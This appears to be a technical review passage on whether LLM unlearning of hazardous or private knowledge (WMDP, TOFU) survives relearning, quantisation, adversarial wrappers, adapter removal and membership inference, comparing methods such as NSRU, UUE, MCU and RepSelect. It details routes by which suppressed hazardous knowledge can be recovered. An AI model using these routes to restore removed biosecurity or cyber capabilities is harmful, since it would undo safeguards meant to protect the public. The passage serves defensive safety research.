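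When deadlines allow, handling several requests together is safer. MRP scored 0.988 when it unlearned all four school subjects at once and 0.905 when it unlearned them one by one.

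## Whether the forgotten knowledge returns

Unlearning may only suppress information, which stays in the weights even though the model fails to produce it for the prompts it receives. If unlearning instead removes the information from the weights, restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

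Preserved utility doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Suppose an engineer puts a filter in front of the original model that refuses every question about the forgotten authors. The model's retained scores stay the same and its forget scores drop, although no weight has changed. A model retrained without the forget set would also do well on both. Low forget scores can mislead too. In the NSRU ablation, the model imitated the safe replies while most of the original answers remained extractable.

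### Separate and merged adapters

Switching off an NSRU adapter restores the original model, as with UUE. Removing a ReGLU adapter leaves a damaged model, because that adapter holds part of the original weights.

Merging removes this switch but does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone. A merged NSRU matrix differs from the original by a matrix of rank at most 64, so another rank-64 adapter could cancel the change exactly. Someone without the original weights would have to find that adapter by training, and the low rank alone does not make it hard to find.

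Reversing an activation, as UUE aims to do, also preserves the information in it. In the earlier example with λ₁ = 0.1, UUE turns the forget activation (2,1,1) into about −0.82 times itself. A later step could recover the original activation by multiplying the result by about −1.22. With λ₁ = 1, the activation becomes zero, which destroys the information at that point in the network.

### Reworded prompts and adversarial wrappers

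Ju and colleagues tested whether NSRU still suppresses forgotten content when the prompt changes. For TOFU's 5% setting, they used transformed questions, such as filling a gap in a sentence or picking the odd one out. NSRU gave the forgotten content a probability of about 0.00001 in the gap test and had the lowest odd-one-out score of the six methods, 0.21. On multiple-choice questions about retained material, it scored 0.558, and the next best method, NPO, scored 0.394. The comparison leaves out the original model, so it is unclear how much of the low odd-one-out score comes from unlearning.

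The researchers translated the WMDP questions into Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and separately wrapped them in adversarial text. Biosecurity accuracy stayed between 24.4% and 24.7% across languages and reached at most 26.6% with adversarial text. Cybersecurity accuracy was 27.2% in English, no higher in translation, and at most 29.5% with adversarial text. The highest biosecurity score is below the 27.3% in the main results, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed slightly between the two experiments.

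The wrapper results show that suppression extends beyond the exact wording used in training. The translation results are weaker evidence, because Ju and colleagues report no scores for the original Zephyr-7B in those languages, and a model with weak Russian would score near chance even without unlearning.

The projector's geometry gives a reason to test more wrappers, because one that looks very much like retained text could weaken the suppression. Added text that changes an activation only inside the retain subspace leaves the editable part (I − P)x unchanged at first. The model then rescales the activation to a standard size before applying the query, key and value matrices, which can shrink the editable part. Suppose the projector protects the first two coordinates and a wrapper changes the forget activation from (2,1,1) to (6,1,1). Rescaling it to its original length reduces the editable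 coordinate from 1 to 0.40, so the adapter's response falls by 60%.

### Membership inference on UUE

A membership inference attack tests whether a text was in a model's training data. Wang and colleagues used Min-k% Prob, which uses the probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, on Phi-1.5B after unlearning 1% of TOFU. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a score separates two groups, with 0.5 meaning no separation. In their convention, a higher AUC means that the forget texts look more like texts that weren't in the training data. The AUC was 0.439 for the original model, 0.637 for UUE, 0.615 for UUE-L and 0.613 for RMU.

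Wang and colleagues treat this as supplementary evidence because such scores depend heavily on which texts serve as members and non-members. They also say they offer no formal privacy guarantee.

A higher score also isn't necessarily better. UUE's score is further from 0.5 than the original model's, so the forget texts may have become recognisable because they are unusually improbable. A model trained only on the retained data would provide a target score, but the comparison does not include one. The forget set also has only 40 questions, so the standard error is about 0.04 or more, and the differences between UUE, UUE-L and RMU are too small to rank them.

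None of these tests changes the weights. Ju and colleagues cite evidence that later fine-tuning can undo unlearning, but they do not fine-tune models unlearned with NSRU to check, and Wang and colleagues do not do this for UUE or UUE-L. The ReGLU results described earlier also come from tests run directly after unlearning.

### Dominant components recover first

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of an activation change during unlearning and which parts further training restores. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on a forget set about cybersecurity and found the principal components of the feed-forward outputs in all 32 layers. For each component, they measured its share of the total change during unlearning and its recovery ratio, the fraction of the component's change that relearning reversed.

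Most of the change occurred in a few dominant components, those with the most variance. These also recovered the most, often by more than 90%, while minor components recovered much less. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking (a loss that pushes feed-forward outputs to be orthogonal to their original values). It held under full fine-tuning and with LoRA adapters of rank 8, 16, 32 and 64, so low rank alone does not shift forgetting to components that are hard to restore.

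Xiao, Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of training in which small weight changes have linear effects. If the relearning texts share the forget set's main directions, the recovery ratio of a component with variance σ² after T steps is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change in the larger one, it has reversed only about 4.5% of the change in the smaller one. The measured ratios for minor components are less certain than those for dominant ones, since they divide by changes that were tiny to begin with.

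Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant part of each forget activation before computing the loss. It subtracts the components along the average activation and the leading centred principal directions, 32 directions in all for cybersecurity and 8 for biosecurity. Changing the dominant part therefore does little to reduce the loss. The printed formula is an exact projection only if the average is perpendicular to the other directions, which centring does not ensure.

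The researchers tested durability by unlearning a set of facts, retraining the model on four fifths of them, and measuring accuracy on the remaining fifth. They also combined MCU with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier method that removes dominant components from the gradients. The table gives accuracy on WMDP questions.

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | Bio, unlearned | Bio, retrained |
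|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
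| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

RMU leaves cybersecurity accuracy near chance, but retraining restores nearly all of the lost accuracy. Adding only MCU makes little difference. The held-out fifth contains only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biosecurity questions, so a gain of one point could easily be chance. MCU helps much more when combined with CIR, and the strongest combination keeps MMLU accuracy within a point of the original 65.1%. On Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR also lowers accuracy after retraining by 5 to 9 points on both WMDP domains.

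Two controls support the explanation. When Xiao, Xu and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. Removing 32 directions from the middle of the spectrum gave 36.9%. MCU's lower accuracy of 31.6% therefore comes from which directions it removes rather than how many.

MCU is not always the best addition to CIR. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model towards weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, reduced post-retraining accuracy on cybersecurity to 28.5% when combined with MLP Breaking and CIR. On biosecurity it gave 31.4%, worse than MCU.

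### Damping the largest gradient components

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) modifies the gradient instead of the loss. It first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set so that the model openly shows the unwanted behaviour. With the adapter active, the method computes one weight gradient over the whole forget set for each feed-forward matrix, then uses a singular value decomposition to damp the gradient's leading components. It updates the weights once with the filtered gradient and discards the adapter. LoRA helps to find the update, but the update itself is not low-rank.

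RepSelect divides the gradient's component along each of the top 512 directions by the ratio of that direction's singular value to the smallest of the 512, on both the input and the output side. If three components have singular values of 100, 10 and 1, dividing on one side makes all three equal to 1. Dividing on the other side as well gives 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the strongest component becomes the weakest.

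Sondej and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (15.7 billion parameters) on five forget sets covering hazardous biology, cybersecurity, real people, abusive replies about animals, and sycophancy. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on WikiText had moved a fixed distance from the original model's. They then fine-tuned each model on related texts that did not overlap with the test set, and recorded the highest probability it gave the unwanted answers.

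In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods, with a median of 10. Fine-tuning after unlearning raised the probability from 0.017 to 0.033 for hazardous biology on Llama, and from 0.090 to 0.183 for abusive replies on Qwen, where much of the behaviour came back.

The ratios are large partly because the other methods were weak. On hazardous biology, NPO and RMU caused almost no forgetting before they reached the limit on WikiText, so the comparison shows that RepSelect is more selective but gives little evidence about whether their forgetting would have lasted. The results on abusive replies are better evidence of durability, because several methods caused as much forgetting as RepSelect on Llama, and fine-tuning then reversed nearly all of theirs.

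Accuracy after RepSelect also stayed low when the prompts included five worked examples, which can bring back suppressed answers. Llama scored 0.1% on the biology questions, compared with 51.7% without unlearning. Guessing would score about 25%, so a score this low suggests that the model had largely stopped choosing an option. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed than it appears.

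Sondej and colleagues argue that the dominant forget directions are unsafe to edit because retained text shares them. On Llama, the top 50 accounted for 36.4% of the retain set's variance. The top directions corresponded to common words and broad topic words such as "virus", and the lower ones to specialised content. In a simulated attack, 34% of the update within the directions examined fell in the top 50. The share was similar for the other unlearning methods, at 33% to 41%, but only 6% for RepSelect.

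They report that the ratio of forget to retain variance falls from about 4 in the top directions to 1.3 or 1.4 in the bottom ones. This would make the top directions more specific to the forget set, contrary to their conclusion. But they may have mislabelled the ratio, since elsewhere they describe a fourfold difference in retain variance alone. An experiment that does not depend on the ratio supports their conclusion better. When they confined updates to one band of components at a time, updates to the lower-variance bands generally caused more forgetting and less recovery.

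Longer training produced stronger immediate forgetting but weaker forgetting after an attack. Better scores right after unlearning therefore do not imply more durable forgetting.

### What carries over to orthogonal low-rank updates

If the directions that retained text uses most are also the easiest to restore, an update that avoids them could cause less collateral damage and last longer. A later variant of RepSelect supports this idea most directly. It takes the directions from the retain set's gradient and divides by the squared singular values, which approximate the retain set's variances. This approximately maximizes the effect on the forget loss for a given effect on retained text.

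The method acts like a softer version of the retain projector. In the earlier example, where two retained directions had energies of 8.53 and 0.47, it would reduce the first component of the update to about 5% on that side and leave the second unchanged. With squared singular values, the retain-based version did better after retraining than the forget-based one on real people, sycophancy and abusive replies for all three models. For real people on Qwen, the retain-based version scored 23.8% and the forget-based one 37.5% (lower is better). On WMDP, the two were within 0.8 points of each other. Sondej and colleagues now recommend the retain-based version, though their main results use the original design.

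Damping only the output side of the retain gradient barely helped, while damping both sides beat either side alone in 14 of 15 cases. This gives some reason to doubt that an output-side constraint is enough to keep forgotten knowledge from returning. The evidence is only indirect for ReGLU, because its penalty uses the directions of output activations rather than output gradients.

NSRU and UUE constrain which inputs their updates affect, but not the directions in which those updates change the output. UUE's target is nearly the opposite of the original activation, so it mostly changes the activation's dominant components. Xiao, Xu and colleagues found that relearning restores these components most easily. UUE's null-space constraint on the input therefore does not give it the resistance to relearning that MCU is designed to have.

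The choice of retain set also affects whether the knowledge returns. Suppose activations on the forget set have an energy of 100 in a direction shared by all text, 50 in one shared by biology texts, and 1 in one specific to the fact. A projector built from general text protects only the direction shared by all text, so most of the forgetting can still happen in the biology direction. By the MCU formula, if relearning from other biology texts reversed 95% of the change in that direction, it would reverse only about 6% of the change in the fact-specific one. A retain set of closely matched biology texts would protect the biology direction too and push the update towards the fact-specific one.

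ReGLU's initialisation might be poorly suited to durable unlearning. RILA favours output directions with high forget energy, which are likely to include dominant components. ReGLU's penalty could partly offset this by pushing the adapter away from the main retained outputs.

The experiments on MCU and RepSelect do not test these predictions. Xiao, Xu and colleagues showed that ordinary LoRA unlearning has the same pattern of change and recovery as full fine-tuning, but they did not use a retain-subspace projector in their LoRA experiments. A direct test would merge each constrained adapter into the model, retrain the model on part of the forget set, and measure how much of the rest returns. It would also need an unconstrained adapter, trained to the same level of forgetting, for comparison.

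TOFU would be a poor choice for that test. Sondej and colleagues avoid it because the model learns about the invented authors through fine-tuning, and forgetting may look more durable for such recently added knowledge than for knowledge from the original training. WMDP is more suitable because it tests knowledge the model already has before the experiment starts.

### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds weights to a small set of values so that they can be stored with fewer bits, usually to save memory. Xiao, Xu and colleagues note that this can unintentionally revive unlearned knowledge, but they did not test MCU under quantisation. Ju and colleagues list a 2026 paper by Abitante and colleagues on quantisation-robust unlearning with LoRA among related methods, but report no quantised results for NSRU. Wang and colleagues report none for UUE or UUE-L.

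Rounding can cancel much of a small merged update. If the permitted values are 0.02 apart and unlearning changes each weight by 0.001, about 95% of the weights round to the same value as before. The other 5% move by a full step of 0.02, and their combined effect may preserve some of the update, so the forgetting may survive. The outcome depends on the size of the update relative to the rounding step, and the update's rank does not determine that ratio.

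An engineer can avoid rounding the update by quantising only W0 and keeping the adapter separate at higher precision. But then anyone with the model files can switch the adapter off.
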